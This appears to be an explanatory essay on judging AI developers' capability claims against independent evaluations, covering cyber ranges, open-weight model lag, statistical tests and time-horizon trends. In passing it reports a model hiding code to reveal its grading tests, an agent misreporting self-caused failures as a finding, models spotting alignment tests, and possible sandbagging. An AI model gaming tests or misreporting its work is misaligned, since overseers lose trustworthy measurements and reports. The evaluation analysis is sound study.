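1. Copy the claim exactly, with its conditions. "The best open model on coding benchmarks" is a narrower claim than "the best open model". If one sentence makes two claims, check them separately.
2. Decide whether it is a claim about a level, a ranking or a trend. A ranking needs results for both models, and a trend needs several models released over time.
3. Find a test of the same ability by someone other than the developer.
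4. Check that the model version and settings match, including the checkpoint, safeguards, scaffold and token budget.
5. Compare the difference between the results with the uncertainty in each.
6. Record "supported", "contradicted" or "not tested".

An independent result supports a claim if it would be surprising if the claim were false, and contradicts the claim if it would be surprising if the claim were true. Any other claim is "not tested", even if an evaluator tried to check it but didn't get a usable answer. For example, a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50-hour time horizon would be "not tested", because METR's measurement ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. In one task, METR found that the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would be marked on.

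Level claims are hard to contradict, because a failure may reflect only a poor setup. The verdict should be "contradicted" only if the evaluator matched the developer's conditions and the model still failed repeatedly.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". "Strikingly" is too vague to test, so a reader has to restate the description as a specific claim, such as that the model can attack a company's network without human help.

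AISI tested this with "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulated attack on a network of about 20 machines. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It got stuck in the office-network part of AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", so its failure there showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint supplied by Anthropic solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

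The claim is therefore supported for small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already reach. Neither range had defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, so that stronger claim was "not tested".

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish "The Last Ones". It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's May results.

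This second result made it less likely that Mythos Preview had succeeded because a quirk of the range suited Anthropic's training. If only Anthropic's model had been able to do this, governments could have relied on Anthropic to restrict access. With two developers reaching the same point within weeks, that would no longer be enough. According to gentic.news, AISI warned that cyber skills were emerging from general improvements in AI, which would mean that other developers could expect to reach the same level without aiming for it.

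It is tempting to go further and say that 6 of 10 beats 3 of 10, so Anthropic's model is the better hacker. Ten attempts each are too few to show this. Suppose the two models are equally good. Between them they succeeded 9 times in 20 attempts, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 succeed. In 31,060 of these, Mythos Preview gets six or more of the successes. In another 31,060, GPT-5.5 does. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

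p = (31,060 + 31,060) / 167,960 ≈ 0.37.

By Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. Researchers usually want this probability, the p-value, to be below 0.05 before they call a difference real. The same calculation applies to the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which also scored 3 and 6.

A p of 0.37 doesn't show that the models are equal either. If their true success rates were 60% and 30%, an evaluator would need nearly 50 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05. AISI puts the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 50 attempts at that price would cost a little over $4,000 per model. The average number of steps completed gives more information from the same runs, since it distinguishes a model that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 5.

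AISI's shorter tasks don't show clearly whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview is better at hacking. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to gentic.news, but AISI's April report gave Mythos Preview 73%, which would put it ahead. The two Mythos Preview scores may come from different runs or slightly different tasks, and they differ by more than the 2.8 points between the models in the gentic.news figures. The "Cooling Tower" results favour Anthropic's model, the only one to have completed it by May. Even so, the claim "Mythos Preview is better at hacking than GPT-5.5" is best recorded as "not tested".

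### OpenAI's Astra models and Zero Energy

OpenAI's claim about its Astra models is much more specific. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and later concluded that it had. OpenAI defines a model as reaching this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

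Zero Energy, which AISI describes as its hardest cyber range, is relevant to the second route. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no deliberate weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none.

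Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the run counts, times and costs, drawing on AISI's technical report:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

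A small number of runs can be enough to show that two models differ. If one model succeeds in all 12 attempts and another fails all five, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value below 0.001. The exact success rate is less certain, because 12 successes in 12 independent attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Both Astra models passed every time, so success rates can't separate them. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to last, but these models saturated it on first use. They still differ in time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run was almost three times as fast as the other model's. Its widely reported time of 5 hours 18 minutes was its best run. Those five hours were spent breaking into a network and AISI's five months were spent building one, so the two figures, which some coverage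 compared, don't measure the same task.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. The models had only a high-level goal, found their own way in, and built or repaired tools. AISI had not seen them do this kind of "original and experimental security research" in its ranges before. However, Zero Energy may not count as "hardened", the word OpenAI's definition uses, because it had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the network would.

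Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, was more cautious about the older of the two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Both evaluators can be right, because a network can follow many good security practices without being fully hardened. The evidence supports OpenAI's claim if "hardened" means a carefully configured network that nobody is monitoring. The evidence is weaker for a network with active defenders, and the lack of improvement in evasion is a reason not to assume that Astra would do as well there.

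Zero Energy shows large progress within one company, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94%, leaving GPT-6 Astra only 6 points to gain. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures don't establish that it lacks the ability. GPT-6.2 Sol is a separate, newer model that AISI did not include.

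The claim that OpenAI has the most capable model for hacking is still "not tested", because the result doesn't compare OpenAI's models with other developers'. The Astra models would probably beat the spring 2026 version of Mythos Preview, which solved an easier range in only 6 of 10 attempts. But Anthropic has released newer Mythos models, and AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for any of them. AISI expects to test other developers' models later.

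AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November with the cyber safeguards off, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. AISI therefore did not test what the public can do with the model. Finding out whether an ordinary subscriber could use it to attack a company would require a test of the safeguards at launch.

### Whether open-weight models have nearly caught up

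In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) said that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, could match the "agentic capabilities" of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* said that open-weight models had "nearly caught the frontier". The following month, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, warned that the US was in danger of losing the AI race. Sacks noted that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top Frontend Code Arena, an AI evaluation platform.

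These claims cover different abilities, and some are true without implying the others. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) pointed out that these results support a narrow claim about assisted security analysis. They don't show that GLM-5.2 can match Mythos models at building exploits or searching for unknown flaws on its own.

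To measure how many months an open-weight model is behind closed models, AISI finds an older closed model with about the same score and counts the time between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each made five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks and also attempted "The Last Ones". CAISI uses a similar comparison, but its overall figure also covers subjects such as mathematics and science.

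| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
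| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |

AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 on both the short tasks and the cyber range. It fits DeepSeek V4 Pro only on the short tasks. On the cyber range, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which was already behind the cyber frontier then. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and says it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job.

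AISI's earlier range of 6 to 10 months covered open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The evidence that the gap has narrowed since then is moderate. The old and new ranges overlap, the new one rests on two models, and AISI did not publish the 2025 tests. The lag in months also depends on when developers release models. AISI's choice of token limit doesn't seem to explain the result, because the same closed models still matched the open-weight models most closely when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. AISI made no special effort to get the best from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

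A lag of four months means that closed models were at GLM-5.2's level four months earlier, not that the two groups are nearly equal today. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already produced some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. If the leading models are improving quickly, the difference in ability can grow even while the lag stays short.

Price, however, favors GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts help if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

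AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models had managed 6 and 7. Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.02 for 7 against 1 and about 0.06 for 6 against 1, so even this gap is borderline on success counts alone. The other results make the gap clearer. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of exploit. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

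Kimi K3's 17 steps are close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged, which would put Kimi K3 about five months behind on this one range. It was ahead of GLM-5.2, which averaged 11. These results contradict the "nearly caught up" claim for autonomous hacking in mid-2026. Kimi K3's first place on Frontend Code Arena may still be genuine, because neither government tested its frontend coding.

### When the independent result is lower

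DeepSeek's technical report makes DeepSeek V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI combined the results from many benchmarks with item response theory, the technique that Nguyen and Fithian used on METR's tasks. It expressed ability as a score on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model leads another by d points,

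ratio of odds = 10^(d/400).

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Under the formula, Opus 4.6 has a 76% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. The 95% margins are about 30 points either way, much smaller than the gaps between the scores.

The individual results show where the disagreement with DeepSeek comes from:

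| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% |

The largest gaps are on the last three benchmarks, for which DeepSeek had not reported results. CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond itself and reproduced DeepSeek's figure, and there is no sign that DeepSeek made up its numbers. The discrepancy comes mainly from the choice of benchmarks. A developer that mostly reports results on tests near saturation, where every strong model scores about 90%, will look close to the leader. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results.

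Training on similar questions may also have contributed. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public, so a developer would have had little chance to train on them. But CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and shows a gap of about the same size, so such training can't be the whole explanation.

CAISI's settings probably lowered some absolute scores. CAISI used a simple scaffold and fairly small token budgets, and it acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified results tend to be lower than other evaluators'. This is a good reason not to compare its figure for DeepSeek with a figure Anthropic published for Opus. The effect matters less within CAISI's own table, where every model had the same settings, unless DeepSeek's model needs more tokens than its rivals to do the same work.

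The claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 is thus supported on several public benchmarks and contradicted as a statement about general ability.

Z.ai made a similar claim about coding, describing GLM-5.2 as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the models with equal token budgets, which roughly meets Z.ai's condition. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, with a standard error of 4.5 points, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, with a standard error of 4.0. The standard error of the difference is √(4.5² + 4.0²), or about 6 points. The 19-point gap is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on this test. These results contradict Z.ai's claim for this kind of software engineering,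 though CAISI agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when Z.ai released it.

### A government judging its rivals' models

The obvious objection to these findings is that CAISI, as a US government body, has an interest in finding that Chinese models lag behind. CAISI's summary of its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation reported that the company's models lagged American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption", and warned of risks to national security. Adoption depends on marketing and politics as well as a model's quality, so it is odd to count it as a shortcoming in a technical evaluation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later cited the Kimi K3 test result as evidence that America still led.

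But officials don't all want the same answer. Sacks used Kimi K3's strength to argue for lighter regulation at home, and a finding that China was far behind would have weakened that argument.

CAISI's methods answer part of the objection. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce some of their published scores. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai; scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also published results favorable to the Chinese companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks, a better cost result than CAISI reported for DeepSeek in 2025. CAISI called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, though still behind the leading American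 models.

Evaluators outside the US government have found similar gaps. AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6. AISI is not neutral, since it belongs to an allied government and works closely with CAISI, but some estimates come from outside government. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that put GLM-5, GLM-5.2's predecessor, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit SaferAI also placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

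The objection is stronger for tests that outsiders can't inspect. PortBench, CAISI's private test, provides much of the evidence against DeepSeek's and Z.ai's coding claims. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data, but it also prevents the Chinese developers from checking whether the tasks are fair. CAISI could reduce this problem by letting an evaluator in a third country run PortBench on the same models.

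### When two evaluators agree

AISI's doubling times are 4.7 months for its own cyber tasks and 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. The difference is small enough that leaving out a single model could account for it.

The agreement is good evidence against mistakes that only one evaluator made. For example, AISI based most of its task times on experts' guesses. If those guesses had badly distorted its trend, METR would have been unlikely to get nearly the same answer using different tasks and timings.

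Agreement between AISI's and METR's trends is weaker evidence against mistakes that the two evaluators share. Both assume that the time a task takes people is a good measure of how hard it is for AI, and both use mostly self-contained tasks that a program can score. If developers have trained their models heavily on that kind of work, both trends will be steeper than progress on messier work. Many models appear in both sets of results, so one unusually strong release would steepen both trends.

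AISI also did both calculations, choosing the starting point, the 80% success rate and the exponential curve for each. These choices are reasonable, but a different team might have made others. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 4.3 in a year, compared with 5.9 for a doubling time of 4.7 months and 7.2 for 4.2 months. All three estimates show fast growth, but they differ enough to matter to anyone planning a year ahead.

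A fuller replication would have another team measure the same ability with new tasks, its own human timings and its own analysis. AISI and CAISI came closer to this with GLM-5.2. They used different cyber tasks, and CAISI estimated difficulty from the models' successes and failures, without human times. Both found that GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6. CAISI runs its agents in AISI's Inspect software, but an error in AISI's human timings could not have produced CAISI's result.

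## From test scores to real work

A score can be a poor guide to how a model would do in a job, even if the test setup was fair, the score held up after a check for cheating, and a second evaluator's result agrees with it.

Test tasks differ from real work mainly because evaluators choose tasks they can mark. "Change the export function so that these twelve tests pass" is a good test task, because a program can check the result and a newcomer can start from the instructions. At work, an engineer might hear about the same problem as "customers keep complaining about exports". The engineer then has to find out which complaints matter, remember why a colleague wrote the code that way, and decide when the fix is good enough.

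METR calls its tasks "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor". It warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, or even do eight hours of an experienced professional's daily work.

Even in programming, passing a test doesn't always mean the work is usable. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, summarises a March 2026 study of AI agents' fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of them. METR adds that agents might do better with more elicitation or human feedback, so a buyer can't just halve every score. The share rejected could also differ between developers. If Model A passes the tests on 80% of the problems and maintainers accept half of those fixes, it produces acceptable fixes for 40% of the problems. If Model B passes on 70% and maintainers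 accept 65% of those fixes, it produces acceptable fixes for about 46%.

Cyber ranges usually leave out the defender, and even a small chance of being caught at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose a model always completes a 32-step attack on an unguarded network. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, the model would succeed only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). Nobody knows the right figure for a real security team, and a careful attacker would try to lower it.

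### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update tried to cover some work that a program can't grade. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including two that matter for automating AI research. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

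However, the models are improving at evaluation design. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is evidently lower than "useful". The graders design evaluations for a living, so they know what a good one looks like, but researchers at another organisation might judge differently. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

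Training is a likely cause of the gap. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results, and this is easier when a program can check the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. In its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

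Other tests of judgment give mixed results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They kept only pairs on which the researchers had strong views, and estimated that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points. Baig and colleagues worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so they had no obvious motive to make an Anthropic model look bad.

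Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also cite analyses of "experimental research taste" in which AI has reportedly already passed a human expert baseline. "Judgment" therefore seems to cover several abilities, and models may be well ahead of people on one and behind on another. A developer that claims its model has good research judgment should specify which ability it means.

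### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the group behind the ECI, has tested models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which covered six leading models and five categories of task. Epoch's staff do these tasks regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would.

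Epoch grades the output against a rubric, a list of what it would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

Evaluators would recognize some of the failures. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' capabilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples or making judgments.

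Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which have the highest ECI scores. This is consistent with the index, because the ECI compares models with each other, and the highest-scoring model can still fall short of what an employer needs.

A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to replacing an employee, because the remaining rubric items may be the hard ones and a single serious mistake can make the rest of the work unusable. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and the model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others. At 65% per item, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per item, it meets all ten about 60% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. A model could therefore improve for a long time without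 finishing any task to standard, then fairly quickly become able to take over many tasks.

Epoch has already removed one task from the test, a basic charting job, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense for a test of what models still can't do, but the remaining tasks understate how much of Epoch's work AI can handle. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, "no model met the standard" could stay true even as staff hand more of their work to AI.

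Epoch is also one small research organisation. The models might do better or worse at another employer's work, and managers there might accept a rougher chart than Epoch's designers would.

### How much faster people work with a better model

A model that can't do a job alone may still help someone do it faster. METR used to measure this by randomly deciding whether software developers could use AI on each task. In early 2026, METR said this method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the results probably understated the benefit. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task had taken.

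METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, published on 30 November, that avoids some of these problems. METR researchers gave everyone the same task, making a script for fine-tuning (further training) a model run faster, and randomly assigned each participant to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time. With Fable 5, participants reached the performance that the Opus 4.6 group had at eight hours after only about 4.4 hours. The speed-up is

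8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8.

All the researchers could use AI, and they couldn't hold back tasks that suited it. Random assignment also kept the better researchers from all choosing the better model, although in a small trial one group can still be stronger by chance.

The 1.8 figure is a comparison between two models, not a speed-up over working without AI, and it doesn't measure how much better the final result was. People who optimise a script often find the big improvements early and then struggle to find small ones. If the Opus 4.6 group made only slight improvements after the first few hours, a small advantage in quality could appear as a large saving in time.

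A pilot like this can show that the method works and that a newer model made a noticeable difference on one task. It can't show how much the difference varies between tasks. Making a script run faster is also the kind of work models are good at, because anyone can time the result. Suppose such tasks take up half of a researcher's week and the newer model doesn't help with the rest. The researcher's overall speed-up would be

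1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.8) ≈ 1.3.

METR reviews such notes less than its full research posts. Both models are Anthropic's, so the pilot doesn't compare developers. The same design could do so if METR assigned some participants to an OpenAI or Google model and used a dozen different tasks.

### The dispute over Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap between test results and real work is enormous. Naam compares benchmark time horizons with figures on their own staff's use of AI that OpenAI published in a November blog post and Google published in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 33 times the length of OpenAI's internal one and 41 times the length of Google's.

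The benchmark horizons in these ratios were converted from ECI scores by extrapolating from how earlier models did on both scales, rather than measured by METR. Naam also gives a converted horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so those internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, the ratios of 33 and 41 imply benchmark horizons between 6 and 7 hours.

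The 26.7-hour figure looks too high. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but at 50% success. With slopes between 0.6 and 1, such a model would have an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 7 hours. That range fits the smaller ratios, but not 133 or 177. Naam's larger ratios are therefore better evidence against the extrapolation than against METR's tests.

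The smaller ratios still leave a large gap, and some of it may arise because METR and the companies time tasks differently. METR's times are for people new to the task. If a company records how long its own employee would need, the same job gets a shorter time. Suppose a job takes an OpenAI employee 12 minutes and a newcomer 36. OpenAI's internal horizon would then be 36 minutes on METR's scale instead of 12, and the ratio would fall from 33 to 11.

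Naam responds to three objections, including that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly lower a model's 80% horizon. The model in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, a slope of 1 and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. If 15% of tasks are impossible at every length, it can reach 80% overall only by passing 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the possible ones. That requires odds of 16 to 1, so its 80% horizon falls to 4/16 of an hour, or 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only to about 2.8 hours. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon.

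Discarding every such failure would be wrong, though, because people also get requests at work that are badly specified or can't be met, and a good employee notices and says so. The fairest way to compare models with people would be to give people the same requests and count how often they succeed.

Another objection is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert from. METR could check this by running its own tasks on the models that OpenAI and Google used internally. A third is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam had little Anthropic data, and criticises the company for making METR redact the best evidence from its study of research at Anthropic. But a 30- or 40-fold lead would be surprising when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are together at the top of the ECI.

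Naam's claim about growth is harder to dismiss. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If employees always took a third as long as newcomers, that would change the horizon's level but not its growth rate. However, four months is a short time, and the tasks may have changed. As models improve, employees probably give them messier work of the same length, which would hold the measured horizon down even if the models got better at every task. METR avoids this problem by using fixed tasks, but those tasks don't show what people choose to delegate.

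OpenAI also reported a gap, according to Newsroom America, with its models doing worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. The outlet adds that people disagree about how to interpret this. A gap of 33 times is consistent with METR's published position, since METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work and 33 times is about one and a half orders of magnitude. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

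Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to a model. How much the two differ is much less certain. To measure the difference, an evaluator would need a random sample of a company's real requests, completion times from people with a known amount of background knowledge, and results from several developers' models on the same requests.

### What the results can support

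Safety depends on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do. A hacking score, whether strong or weak, doesn't show whether a model would attack anyone unprompted or otherwise misuse the abilities it has. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and stated that its summary did not attempt to assess the model's alignment.

Direct tests of behaviour are also becoming less reliable. METR researchers had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and reported that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often notice that an environment looks fake or that a task is a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test can behave well just for the test.

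The table applies to cross-developer results as of early December 2026.

| Claim | Do the results support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One model is better than another on a stated set of tasks | Yes, if the gap is clear | CAISI found a 19-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 on PortBench with equal token budgets |
| More than one developer's model can attack a small, undefended network without help | Yes | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both finished "The Last Ones" |
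| AI is improving quickly at checkable software and cyber tasks | Yes | AISI and METR found similar trends with different tasks |
| AI is improving at work that needs judgment | Partly | METR's ratings for evaluation design rose, but models still lag on some tasks and the trend is unclear |
| The leading models can do an employee's work unaided | Partly | Epoch has partly automated one charting step, but no model met its standard on the tasks that remain |
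| A model lacks a dangerous ability | Partly | A failure may reflect a poor setup, a small budget or deliberate underperformance |
| A model can break into a company while a security team is watching | Not addressed | AISI's published ranges had no human defenders |
| One developer's model makes staff more productive than another's | Not addressed | METR's pilot compared two Anthropic models on one task |
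| A model is safe | Not addressed | Capability tests don't measure how a model will choose to behave, or whether a company's safeguards will hold |

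## Using the results in forecasts

Forecasters use the same results to estimate when AI will be able to do things it can't do yet. They usually fit a trend to the strongest models released so far, whichever company made them, and extend it. This only works if evaluators run the same tests on every developer's models, because the lead passes between companies and each company's progress speeds up at different times.

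The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gave an example in a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The highest score on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI's models sped up and overtook everyone else's. Anthropic's models also roughly doubled their rate of improvement, but not until late 2025, when they caught up. Someone following only Anthropic would have missed the 2024 change and could now mistake Anthropic's speed-up for a new doubling in the pace of AI as a whole. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if its pace had doubled twice.

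### Extending the trend

If the longest time horizon today is H₀ and it doubles every d months, then m months from now it will be

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/d).

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months. Starting from 27 hours, the two rates give:

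| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About 270 hours | About 2,700 hours |
| 7 months | About 89 hours | About 290 hours |

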